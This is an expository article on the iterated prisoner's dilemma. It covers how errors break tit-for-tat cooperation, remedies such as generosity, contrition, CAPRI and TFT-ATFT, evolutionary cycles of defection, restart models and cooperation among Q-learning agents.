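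The researchers then reran the original field with each move having a 1 per cent chance of being flipped. Average cooperation fell to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, k42r, came tenth, and tit for tat finished below it. K42r mostly plays tit for tat, but it has routines for escaping alternating defections and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks the opponent's record, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly defects. Knight and colleagues point out that the noisy rerun is a little unfair to the other entrants, many of whom would probably have added such routines if the rules had mentioned errors.

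### How one mistake starts a cycle of retaliation

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the first defects by mistake, so the outcome is DC. Each then copies the other's last move, which gives CD, then DC, then CD again. In this cycle each player averages 2.5 points per round.

Another mistake ends this cycle, either in mutual cooperation or in mutual defection. After DC, the next outcome should be CD. If the second player cooperates by mistake, the pair returns to CC, but if the first player defects by mistake, the pair moves to DD and stays there until another mistake restarts the alternation.

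The long-run average follows from how often the pair makes each of these moves. Let each player err with a small probability e per round. The pair leaves CC for the alternating cycle with probability of about 2e, because either player can slip. It leaves the cycle for CC with probability of about e, because only one player's slip leads there. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance:

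(share of CC) × 2e = (share of alternation) × e.

The same equation holds for DD. So the pair spends half of all rounds alternating, a quarter in CC and a quarter in DD, and each player averages

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who tossed coins would also average 2.25. The error rate cancels out of the equation, so even one mistake in a million moves would eventually bring the average down to that level, though far more slowly. A perception error starts the same cycle. A player who misreads a cooperation as a defection retaliates in the next round, which the other player sees as an unprovoked defection.

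### Generosity

The simplest remedy is to let some defections pass. Per Molander worked out in 1985 how generous a player can afford to be, and generous tit for tat was the strategy that eventually took over in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of 1992. A larger q ends retaliation sooner but makes defection more profitable. For an endless match, Murase and Baek give the limit below which defection does not pay:

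q* = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

Each term rules out a different way of exploiting a generous player. A player who defects once gains T − R. The generous player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the defector's payoff by R − S. Defecting once brings no net gain if the expected loss, (1 − q)(R − S), is at least T − R, and rearranging this gives the first term. A player who always defects earns T in a share q of rounds and P in the others. The average payoff, P + q(T − P), must not exceed R, which gives the second term.

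With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so q should not exceed 1/3, the value at which a single defection breaks even.

Generosity restores cooperation after both implementation errors and perception errors, because the player doesn't need to know who was at fault. But the right q depends on the payoffs, which players may not know exactly. And although a defector earns less against a generous player than it would by cooperating, it still earns more than the generous player does.

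### Contrition

A player using contrite tit for tat, which Robert Sugden described in 1986 and Robert Boyd analysed in 1989, accepts retaliation for its own mistakes. Each player is in either good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. The rule calls for defection only when a player is in good standing and the other is in bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting when the rule calls for cooperation, and regains it by cooperating.

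If the first of two contrite players defects by mistake, the outcome is DC and the first player is in bad standing. In the next round it cooperates, while the second player defects, as the rule allows. Both are now in good standing, so they cooperate again two rounds after the mistake. Compared with mutual cooperation, the first player gains 2 points and then loses 3, while the second loses 3 and then gains 2. Each ends up 1 point worse off, so a player does not benefit from defecting this way on purpose.

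Contrition fails after a perception error, because the players no longer agree about who is in good standing. Suppose the second player misreads a cooperation as a defection and retaliates. The first player sees an unjustified defection and retaliates, and the second player considers that retaliation unjustified too. The pair then alternates as two tit-for-tat players do.

Whether contrition restores cooperation also depends on the partner. If a contrite player defects by mistake against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, it can end the retaliation by cooperating while the other player retaliates. But if the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player copies the punishment, and the two take turns defecting. A generous player can end this cycle whoever started it.

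This fits the results of noisy tournaments. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a program that replays the 63 strategies of the second tournament with an adjustable amount of noise. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift in tournaments with random errors in carrying out moves, and in ecological simulations, where a strategy's share of the population grows with its score. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit for tat restored cooperation even more effectively against strategies that had. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

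### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1993 as an alternative to tit for tat, restores cooperation after misreadings as well as slips. A player who misreads the other's cooperation as defection switches to defection. From then on, both players see the same moves and recover as they would from a slip.

A player who defects once and then returns to the rule earns T + P over two rounds instead of 2R. Deliberate defection therefore gains nothing in an endless match if T + P is no more than 2R. At the usual payoffs both totals are 6, so the rule only just deters a patient opponent.

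### Efficiency against defensibility

Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift are efficient, meaning that two players using the same one nearly always cooperate when errors are rare. They are not defensible, because an opponent can outscore them indefinitely. Tit for tat is defensible but not efficient. No deterministic strategy that remembers only one round can be both efficient and defensible.

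The players' scores differ only in rounds of CD or DC. In any cycle an opponent can bring about, a defensible strategy must therefore be the only defector at least as often as it is the only cooperator. Against an opponent who always defects, the only possible outcomes are CD and DD, so the strategy must defect after both or lose points repeatedly. To be efficient, it must cooperate after CC. Cooperating after DC as well makes it tit for tat, which gets caught in retaliation, while defecting after DC makes it the memory-one version of grim trigger, which ends in mutual defection.

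Contrite tit for tat avoids this problem by tracking each player's standing as well as the last moves. A longer memory also works. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that look back two rounds, Murase and Baek count 7,639 that are efficient, 2,144 that are defensible and 8 that are both, which they call friendly rivals. With three rounds of memory, about 7 trillion strategies are friendly rivals, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

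Two players who both use a friendly rival are in equilibrium when errors are very rare. An opponent that switches to another strategy cannot outscore the friendly rival, and the two players' combined payoff cannot average more than 2R per round. The opponent therefore averages at most R, which it would have earned without switching. A player can announce that it will use a friendly rival without becoming exploitable.

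### Combining tit for tat with its opposite

Yi and colleagues searched the two-round strategies for ones that also outscore a player who always cooperates. Without this requirement, unconditional cooperators can spread through a population unnoticed and give defectors someone to exploit. Only four strategies passed, and they differed only in how they responded when both players made a mistake in the same round. Only one of the four also recovered cooperation in that case.

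The researchers call it TFT-ATFT because it combines tit for tat with anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move. A player normally uses tit for tat and switches to anti-tit-for-tat after its own mistake. It switches back when both players cooperate again, or when it cooperates twice in a row and the other player defects both times. The table shows what two such players do after one of them makes a mistake.

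| Round | Player who slipped | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, by mistake | C |
| 1 | D, the opposite of the partner's C | D, copying the slip |
| 2 | C, the opposite of the partner's D | D, copying the D of round 1 |
| 3 | C, the opposite of the partner's D | C, copying the C of round 2 |

The second defection, in round 1, helps restore cooperation because the partner is about to retaliate anyway. If the player who slipped cooperated in round 1, the outcome would be CD, its tit-for-tat rule would make it retaliate in round 2, and the players would begin alternating defections. Defecting instead brings both players to DD, and the player who slipped can then cooperate twice in a row while its partner returns to cooperation.

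Cooperating twice in a row, which would normally invite exploitation, is safe here because only the player's own mistake can trigger it, and an opponent cannot cause that mistake. The opponent can only take advantage of a mistake when one occurs.

Recovery from established mutual defection is much slower. Two TFT-ATFT players keep defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake, and both cooperate from the next round on. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that takes about 50 rounds.

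### Five rules for friendly rivalry

With three rounds of memory, a pair can recover faster. Murase and Baek found 839 different recovery paths among the three-round strategies that meet all three requirements. The most common one takes two rounds, the minimum possible, because a defensible strategy has to punish at least once. The partner defects once while the player who slipped cooperates, and then both cooperate. From the strategies that follow this path, Murase and Baek picked one that people can easily understand and named it CAPRI after its five rules:

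1. **Cooperate** as long as both players have been cooperating.
2. **Accept** punishment after mistakenly defecting, by cooperating while the other player retaliates.
3. **Punish** a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. **Defect** in every other situation.

CAPRI works for any payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, so a player does not have to calculate a value such as q*. Murase and Baek consider it closer to grim trigger than to tit for tat, because the fifth rule applies whenever the other player does something unexpected, even if it is kind. If a CAPRI player defects by mistake and the other player keeps cooperating, the CAPRI player defects again, and it goes on defecting against someone who always cooperates. TFT-ATFT does the same. This is intentional, because both strategies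 are required to outscore unconditional cooperators. They reliably restore cooperation with a partner using the same strategy, but after a mistake they can keep exploiting a more forgiving partner.

Both TFT-ATFT and CAPRI have trouble when a player misreads the other's move. Yi and colleagues note that two TFT-ATFT players take on the order of 1/e rounds to return to cooperation after a misreading. Recovery is this slow because, under their table of moves, the players fall into alternating retaliation that only another error can end. Two CAPRI players do worse. Under Murase and Baek's table of moves, a single misreading leads to mutual defection within four rounds, and both players keep defecting until one cooperates by mistake.

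The next table compares the remedies when each plays a copy of itself at the usual payoffs. Losses are in points relative to unbroken cooperation.

| Strategy | Rounds to CC after a slip | Loss to the player who slipped | Loss to the partner | After a misreading | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 0 | 3 | Recovers | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 0 | 5 | Recovers | No |
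| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1 | Alternating retaliation | Yes |
| TFT-ATFT | 3 | 3 | 3 | Alternating retaliation | Yes |
| CAPRI | 2 | 1 | 1 | Mutual defection | Yes |

The defensible strategies in the table split the loss from an accidental defection evenly, but they depend on both players sharing a record of who defected first. The other two do not need a shared record because they sometimes cooperate with a player who has just defected, but an opponent can exploit that.

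### When the players take turns

These results assume that both players move at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* examines all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states, in a game where the players take turns. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. Each player makes 100 moves, and 5 per cent of moves go wrong.

Win-stay, lose-shift loses its advantage in this game. Two players using it earn an average of 106.5 points each, hardly more than the 104.5 that two tit-for-tat players earn, because neither pair corrects errors. Two players who always cooperate earn 190. A strategy called Forgiver comes close, with 174.8. It cooperates until the other player defects, responds with a single defection, and then cooperates again whatever the other player has done in the meantime.

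Suppose two Forgivers are playing and the first defects by mistake. The second defects in reply, and the first, which does not take its own mistake into account, defects in return. Each has now retaliated once, so both go back to cooperating. Tit for tat would keep retaliating until the other player cooperated.

This hurts Forgiver against a permanent defector. Forgiver loses 36.1 points over the match, while the defector gains 148.4, though the defector would have gained more by using Forgiver's strategy too. In an endless match with error rate ε, defectors cannot invade a group of Forgivers if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε). This threshold rises with the error rate, from about 2.3 when 5 per cent of moves go wrong to 2.6 when 10 per cent do.

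### What a longer memory adds

A player who remembers more rounds can be more forgiving of an isolated defection without becoming exploitable. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, calculated this effect for strategies that respond only to the other player's last n moves. In their game, cooperation costs a player c and gives the other player b. With one round of memory, a player can safely cooperate with a probability of up to 1 − c/b after a defection. If the player responds only to the number of defections in the last n rounds, each remembered defection must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb).

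When the benefit is four times the cost, a player with one round of memory can forgive a defection up to 75 per cent of the time. With two rounds of memory, the limit is 87.5 per cent after one defection and 75 per cent after two. In simulated populations, longer memory increased cooperation when strategies could respond to the order of the other player's moves, but made almost no difference when they could only count defections.

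Errors can cancel the benefits of remembering past moves and responding to them. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* calculates how large the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, must be for cooperation to make up more than half of moves in a population whose members imitate successful neighbours. On a network where a single encounter requires a ratio of 10, endless repetition without errors lowers the requirement for deterministic strategies to 3.4 if players respond only to the other player's last move, and to 1.9 if they also take their own last move into account.

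Any error, however small, raises the first of these figures from 3.4 back to 10, so repetition no longer helps. The retaliation cycle probably explains this. Tit for tat is the only strategy in that set that rewards cooperation, and with errors two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time. Strategies that also respond to a player's own last move keep some advantage as long as errors are rare. Longer memory lowers the threshold further if matches are likely to continue, but in short matches players have too little history to use it. The calculation applies when payoffs only weakly influence whom people imitate, so the thresholds may differ where payoffs matter more.

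### How people play when mistakes are common

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that errors also reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played tit for tat. They recommend generosity as the remedy.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied which strategies people choose for themselves. At Harvard, 384 volunteers played a series of matches with changing partners, and each match continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main versions, a computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, so at least one of the two moves was reversed in almost a quarter of rounds. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one.

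A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. At the lowest benefit, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. At the three higher benefits, where cooperation can also be an equilibrium, they cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time. At the highest benefit, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors and 82 per cent when one move in 16 went wrong, but only 59 per cent when one in eight did.

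Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency (not retaliating straight away) from forgiveness (returning to cooperation after retaliating). Errors made people much more lenient. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Forgiveness changed less, with people returning to cooperation in 18 to 33 per cent of rounds after it had broken down, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without errors.

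The researchers then estimated which strategies best explained the choices. Few people used tit for tat. Few used win-stay, lose-shift either, although the researchers had set the highest benefit so that this strategy would be an equilibrium. The most common cooperative strategies were tit for two tats, a version of it that retaliates twice after two defections, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections before defecting permanently. About 65 per cent of people used strategies that depend on more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent in games without errors.

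In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, no strategy accounted for more than 30 per cent of players in any version of the experiment, and a substantial number of players always defected, even where this paid poorly. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the strategies that earned the most were lenient, and many were also forgiving. FORRT's replication database lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

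Some opponents could exploit the leniency that served people well here. Tit for two tats always forgives a single defection, which is more than Glynatsi and colleagues' limit allows. At the highest benefit, an opponent who defected every other round of an error-free match would average 7 points per round against it, compared with 6 for steady cooperation.

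## Can a population that has turned to defection become cooperative again?

A population of defectors can become cooperative again if some players start to reciprocate. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns less than they do, because it cooperates in the first round of every match while they defect. Several tit-for-tat players can earn more than the defectors, because they also meet and cooperate with each other.

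### How strategies spread

The standard model of a very large population is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff in the population).

The equation describes both players who leave more offspring when they score well and players who imitate higher scorers.

Suppose matches last ten rounds, at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat earns 3 points per round against itself and 0.9 against a defector. A defector earns 1.4 against tit for tat and 1 against another defector. If a share x of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat does better when

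3x + 0.9(1 − x) > 1.4x + (1 − x),

which gives x > 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Below that share, tit for tat dies out. Longer matches make the first-round loss less important, so in matches of 100 rounds half a per cent is enough.

The equation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, and it cannot carry a rare one past this threshold. Mutation, which gives a player a new strategy at random, can bring one back, and in a finite population luck can then raise its share. If mutations are rare, as Glynatsi and colleagues explain, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. A mutant that scores the same as everyone else takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N, so selection favours a mutant if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N.

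### From defection to cooperation and back

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied a finite population with three strategies: always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate. Always defect was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that a player would do worse by abandoning when everyone else used it. The population nevertheless kept cycling from always defect to tit for tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect.

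*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that one tit-for-tat player takes over 100 defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the benchmark of 0.01. Once everyone plays tit for tat, unconditional cooperators can spread, because nobody exploits them and they avoid the cycles of retaliation that errors cause. Defectors can then exploit these cooperators. Biologists call this an indirect invasion, because a harmless strategy spreads first and lets in one that the original population would have kept out. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that no strategy in the simultaneous game can resist every indirect invasion if players may use any strategy.

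Generous tit for tat adds a step between tit for tat and always cooperate, and in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations it then kept defectors out. Lorens Imhof and Nowak extended the model in 2010. According to *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, mutants in their model could have any strategy in the space, and each took over with a probability that depended on its payoffs and the population size. Wolfe and Plotkin report that tit for tat again allowed generous players to spread, but the population did not stay generous and kept cycling.

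Generosity also makes the population easier for defectors to invade later. In an endless match with negligible errors, a defector averages 7/3 points per round against generous players with q = 1/3, which is less than the 3 that cooperators earn from each other. But defectors outscore cooperators once unconditional cooperators make up more than a quarter of the population. If the other players use ordinary tit for tat, against which a defector averages only 1 point, the threshold is a half.

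### What mutation and population size change

When mutations are rare, the time a population spends in each phase follows from how often mutants arise and how likely each is to take over. The table is for the three strategies playing ten-round matches without errors. The population changes according to the Moran process, a standard model of finite populations. At each step, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, replaces a player chosen at random. A mutant is equally likely to have either of the two strategies that the rest of the population is not using.

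| Population size | Tit-for-tat players needed to out-earn defectors | Chance that one tit-for-tat mutant replaces defectors | Time at always defect | Time at tit for tat | Time at always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.2% | 19% | 80% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 0.07% | 57% | 43% | 0.1% |

Larger populations spend less time playing always cooperate, because they produce more defecting mutants and each has at least a 40 per cent chance of taking over. Population size does not change how long tit for tat lasts before unconditional cooperators replace it. A population ten times larger produces ten times as many unconditionally cooperating mutants, but each is a tenth as likely to take over.

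The defecting phase is shortest at intermediate population sizes. A population of 100 players produces ten times as many tit-for-tat mutants as a population of 10, and each mutant is only about four times less likely to succeed. At 1,000 players, tit for tat has to spread from one player to 61 by chance, which happens so rarely that the extra mutants do not make up for it. Much larger populations with rare mutations would spend almost all their time in the defecting phase.

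Doubling a low mutation rate halves the length of every phase, so each phase still takes up the same share of time. If mutation is frequent, several strategies are present at once, and a steady supply of tit-for-tat players can bring cooperation back even without luck. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) gives a mathematical account of the cycles in the 2005 simulations and describes them as fluctuations sustained by the randomness of a finite population.

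Mutation can also end defection without producing a population that recovers well. When *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* adds mutation to the replicator equation, always defect becomes unstable, but the population moves to grim trigger. Results also depend on which mutations can occur. Most models let any strategy mutate into any other with equal probability. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible assumptions and found less cooperation. In the three-strategy cycle, for example, defectors would persist much longer if they seldom mutated into tit for tat.

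### Defectors that respond to an invitation

Some strategies behave exactly like defectors until another player offers to cooperate. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) includes such strategies in a game with a known last round, where backward induction leaves only defection. Its "Followers" defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the other player cooperated in that round. Its "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the other player does. After that, both cooperate only as long as the other player does, and each defects after a set round regardless.

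Among defectors, Followers earn the same as everyone else, so their number can grow by chance. Convincers then have someone to cooperate with. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Convincer that defects from round 3 against a Follower that is still cooperating earns 0 + 3 + 5 = 8 points in three rounds. Two defectors earn 3 points each over the same number of rounds.

Lindgren and Verendel prove that the defecting population is stable without these two types if mutation is rare enough. When the two types are included, numerical results show cycles at many payoffs, even at very low mutation rates. Two populations can therefore look the same after turning to defection but differ in how easily they recover.

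### Learners that adjust their own strategies

Wolfe and Plotkin replace imitation with learning. Each player has a reciprocity p, its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and a forgiveness q, its probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small error rate. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b.

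Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which a learner and its opponent cooperate. The opponent responds to the learner's last move, so

x₂ = p₂x₁ + q₂(1 − x₁) = q₂ + (p₂ − q₂)x₁.

The learner receives b when the opponent cooperates and pays c when it cooperates itself. Its average payoff is

bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + [b(p₂ − q₂) − c]x₁.

Raising either p or q makes the learner cooperate more often, which increases x₁. This pays only if the bracket is positive, so the opponent must have

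p₂ − q₂ > c/b.

The strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" both have a difference of zero, so each extra act of cooperation with either lowers the learner's payoff by c and earns nothing in return. Generous tit for tat with q = 1 − c/b has a difference of exactly c/b, and every strategy earns the same against it.

In each learning step, each player calculates its average payoff against the whole population and the payoff gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to p and q would raise that payoff fastest. All players then move along their own gradients at the same time, by an amount that depends on their learning rate. In the main simulations, b is 1, c is 0.5, and the 2,500 players start with random strategies. Learning rates are either 0.2 for everyone or spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39.

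In a random population, reciprocity (p) and forgiveness (q) are equal on average, so players gain by lowering both. Fast learners soon defect almost always. By then, slow learners have barely changed, and they face mostly defectors. They rarely respond to cooperation, so their reciprocity hardly affects their payoff. Against a population of only defectors, the gradient lowers q 999 times as fast as p. The slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness first and continue to reciprocate.

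The population then reaches an unforgiving state, in which every q is at its minimum and only p changes. Whether it becomes cooperative again depends mainly on how reciprocity is distributed among the players at this point. When Wolfe and Plotkin took a population that had learned at varied rates and switched it to low, equal rates, it still became cooperative. Switching a population that had learned at equal rates to varied rates did not prevent defection. The equal-rate population had higher average reciprocity, but it lacked the highly reciprocal players that slow learning had preserved in the varied-rate population.

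If there are enough of these players, the rest move towards tit for tat. In a population where everyone plays either tit for tat or always defect, with b = 1 and c = 0.5, reciprocity rises for everyone only once a little over a third of players use tit for tat. Forgiveness then becomes advantageous too, and the population moves towards generous tit for tat.

In the last stage, the population's average forgiveness settles around q = 1 − c/b, here about 0.5. If it rises above that level, some players start to exploit it by reciprocating less. The others become less forgiving in response, which makes exploitation less profitable, and the swings gradually shrink. After 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 players still had low reciprocity. A longer simulation with a weighted sample of 125 players came very close to generous tit for tat but did not reach it.

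### Recovery after a disturbance

Too much forgiveness can destroy cooperation among these learners. Wolfe and Plotkin raised q by one millionth for all 250 players in a population using generous tit for tat. This lowered p − q to just below c/b, so cooperating no longer increased a player's payoff. With equal learning rates, the population turned permanently to defection. With varied rates, it also moved away from generous tit for tat at first, but slow learners kept reciprocating and the population returned to that strategy.

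The researchers then ran 500 simulations for each type of population, shifting a random share of the players by small random amounts. Every player regained the maximum reciprocity in all the populations with varied rates, but no player did in any population with equal rates.

The proofs cover less than the simulations.

| Result | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An unforgiving population ends at always defect | Proof | Reciprocity is low enough to meet a stated condition; learning rates may differ |
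| An unforgiving population moves to tit for tat | Proof | Enough players reciprocate, and forgiveness stays at its minimum throughout |
| Generous tit for tat is the only resting point at maximum reciprocity | Proof | c/b is below 0.998 |
| Players with equal rates cannot return to generous tit for tat | Proof | The disturbance moves everyone to the same strategy, with p − q below c/b, and the learning rate is not too high |
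| Players with varied rates reach generous tit for tat | Simulation | Rates vary enough and b/c is high enough |
| Players with varied rates return after a disturbance | Simulation | Disturbances are small and start from generous tit for tat |

The second proof describes an idealised case, because forgiveness rises before the population reaches tit for tat. The proof about equal rates does not apply to the 500 simulations, because players in them moved by different amounts.

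None of these results shows recovery from complete defection. If everyone always defects, p − q is zero for every opponent, so each player loses by cooperating more, whatever its learning rate. Varied learning rates can preserve reciprocity through a collapse but not restore it after it has disappeared.

Random changes in strategy can have the same effect as varied learning rates. In further simulations, all players had the same learning rate, but each update included a small random shift in p and q. These populations also settled near generous tit for tat. By contrast, of 1,000 isolated pairs with noisy updates, 98.9 per cent were cooperating less than 5 per cent of the time by step 1,240. The pairs also had a lower learning rate and much weaker noise than the populations, so population size may not explain the whole difference.

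### Starting again with the same partner

When players can end a relationship and start afresh with someone else, a defector can exploit one partner, leave before that partner retaliates and do the same to the next. This earns the defector 5 points in every round if everyone else cooperates with new partners.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a simple version of the game in which each player follows a fixed sequence of moves. If two players' moves ever differ, both restart their sequences. Cooperation is stable only if the sequence opens with enough rounds of mutual defection, which they call a hazing period.

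The necessary length follows from what a cheat can earn. Suppose both players are meant to defect for k rounds and then cooperate. A player who keeps defecting earns P for k rounds and T once, after which the match restarts. For a patient player, cheating does not pay if

(kP + T)/(k + 1) < R, or k > (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the number of hazing rounds, k, must be greater than 1. A cheater averages exactly 3 points per round with one round of hazing, the same as a cooperator, and 7/3 points with two.

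With hazing, a pair loses more points during recovery. It loses 1 point from a mistaken defection, then 4 points in each of the restart's two rounds of mutual defection. The total is 9 points, compared with 3 for generous tit for tat and 5 for win-stay, lose-shift.

Russell and colleagues tested whether a population would adopt such sequences by applying the replicator equation to every possible sequence of m moves, with the last move repeated forever. For patient players at the usual payoffs, their formula implies that always defect takes over from at most 1/(2m − 3) of starting mixes, which is a third for sequences of three moves and a ninth for six.

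Interestingly, 1/(2m − 3) is also the share of tit-for-tat players needed to out-earn defectors in a match of m rounds.

An established population of defectors may not recover even when many starting mixes lead to cooperation. Always defect remains stable against small changes, so a few players who try a cooperative sequence die out. With sequences of six moves, players who defect five times before cooperating turn an otherwise permanently defecting population cooperative if there is more than one of them for every eight permanent defectors.

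Populations also tend to settle on more hazing than they need. The most efficient sequence defects for the minimum number of rounds, but players who defect for longer can exploit it while both are present. In simulations with up to 100,000 starting mixes, more of the mixes led to sequences with longer hazing periods, and the most efficient sequence usually won only when sequences were very short.

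Accidental restarts weaken cooperation further, because players must repeat the hazing even though nobody cheated. If a match restarts by accident with probability ε after each round, a stable cooperative sequence exists only if ε < (R − P)/(T − P). At the usual payoffs, this limit is 0.5 for very patient players with long sequences.

### Leaving for someone else

In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), twenty agents learn for themselves when to leave a partner. They use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run payoff of each choice from experience. After every round, either partner can end the relationship, and both then meet someone from the pool of unpaired agents. New partners know nothing about each other's past.

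The agents first learned to defect against new partners, and over the next several thousand episodes they increasingly defected in later rounds too. They then learned to leave partners who defected after the first round. Once they did, tit for tat and always cooperate replaced defection in continuing relationships. After five million episodes, about 75 per cent of outcomes were mutual cooperation. When paired at random instead of choosing their partners, the agents quickly learned to defect.

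Most agents eventually defected in the first round, stayed with their partner anyway and then cooperated. The opening defection protects them against serial exploiters, because an agent that defects and leaves after every round earns 1 point per round from them instead of 5. Defectors also have a harder time finding a good partner, because cooperators stay together and defectors return to the pool. This may explain why one round of opening defection was enough here, although it is not quite enough under the fixed restart rule.

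When agents could also behave differently in the second round, mutual cooperation was lower, at about 60 per cent after ten million episodes. Most agents then defected in the first two rounds. In a 20-round episode with a single partner, one extra round of defection would lower mutual cooperation by only 5 percentage points, so frequent changes of partner or failed relationships probably explain much of the remaining drop.

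Unlike the learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, these agents recovered from widespread defection without needing a group that still reciprocated. They choose moves partly at random, so they keep trying cooperation even when defection seems better. The experiment does not show how they would respond to a new shock, because the researchers did not disrupt cooperation once it was established.

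## When do independent reinforcement learners come to cooperate?

The agents in Russell and colleagues' second experiment could leave a partner who defected, but two learners who always face each other can only change how they play. The learners in this section are independent, meaning that neither takes into account how its own moves change what the other learns. Whether they come to cooperate depends on what they remember, how much weight they give to later rounds, how fast they learn and what values they start from.

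### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted payoff from making move a in state s and choosing the best moves afterwards. With one round of memory, the states are CC, CD, DC and DD, so the table has eight entries. After every round, the learner corrects the entry for the move it has just made:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

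Here r is the payoff from the round, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the two moves in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one round shifts the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.6, and a learner values defecting after CC at 6. It defects while the other player cooperates, earns 5, and values its best move after DC at 5.5. The updated estimate moves a tenth of the way from 6 to 5 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 8.3, which brings it to 6.23.

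The learner usually makes the move with the higher estimated value, but it also explores. In the most common version, it picks a move at random with probability ε, so it makes the lower-valued move with probability ε/2. The other player cannot tell an exploratory defection from an implementation error, but the learner that made the move learns from the result.

Q-learning finds the best reply to a fixed strategy under suitable conditions, which include trying every move in every state repeatedly. This guarantee does not hold against another learner, because the same move can have different consequences later. A learner might find that defecting after CC yields 5 with no later loss, because the other has not yet learned to retaliate. Once the other does retaliate, this estimate is out of date. Correcting it changes the learner's own play, which makes the other's estimates out of date too.

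### Learners without memory

In 1996 Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites published experiments in which pairs of Q-learners played the game. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues report in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game* that these pairs did not reach mutual cooperation when neither player took past moves into account. A learner without memory has only two estimates, Q(C) and Q(D). It cannot retaliate against a defection, so nothing it learns can deter the other player from defecting.

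Moriyama and colleagues found that such learners can still cooperate for a while if the payoffs favour it. They ran 100 pairs for 1,000 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 4.1, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.25, an exploration probability of 0.1 and no weight on future rounds. Both players cooperated in about 11 per cent of rounds and both defected in about 83 per cent. If both players always preferred defection, exploration alone would lead them both to cooperate in only 0.25 per cent of rounds.

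The unusually high R matters because a single accidental CC has to raise Q(C) above Q(D). After long mutual defection, Q(D) is about 1 and Q(C) is close to 0. One CC then raises Q(C) to 0.25 × 4.1 = 1.025, just above Q(D). With R = 3, Q(C) would reach only 0.75, and both players would keep defecting.

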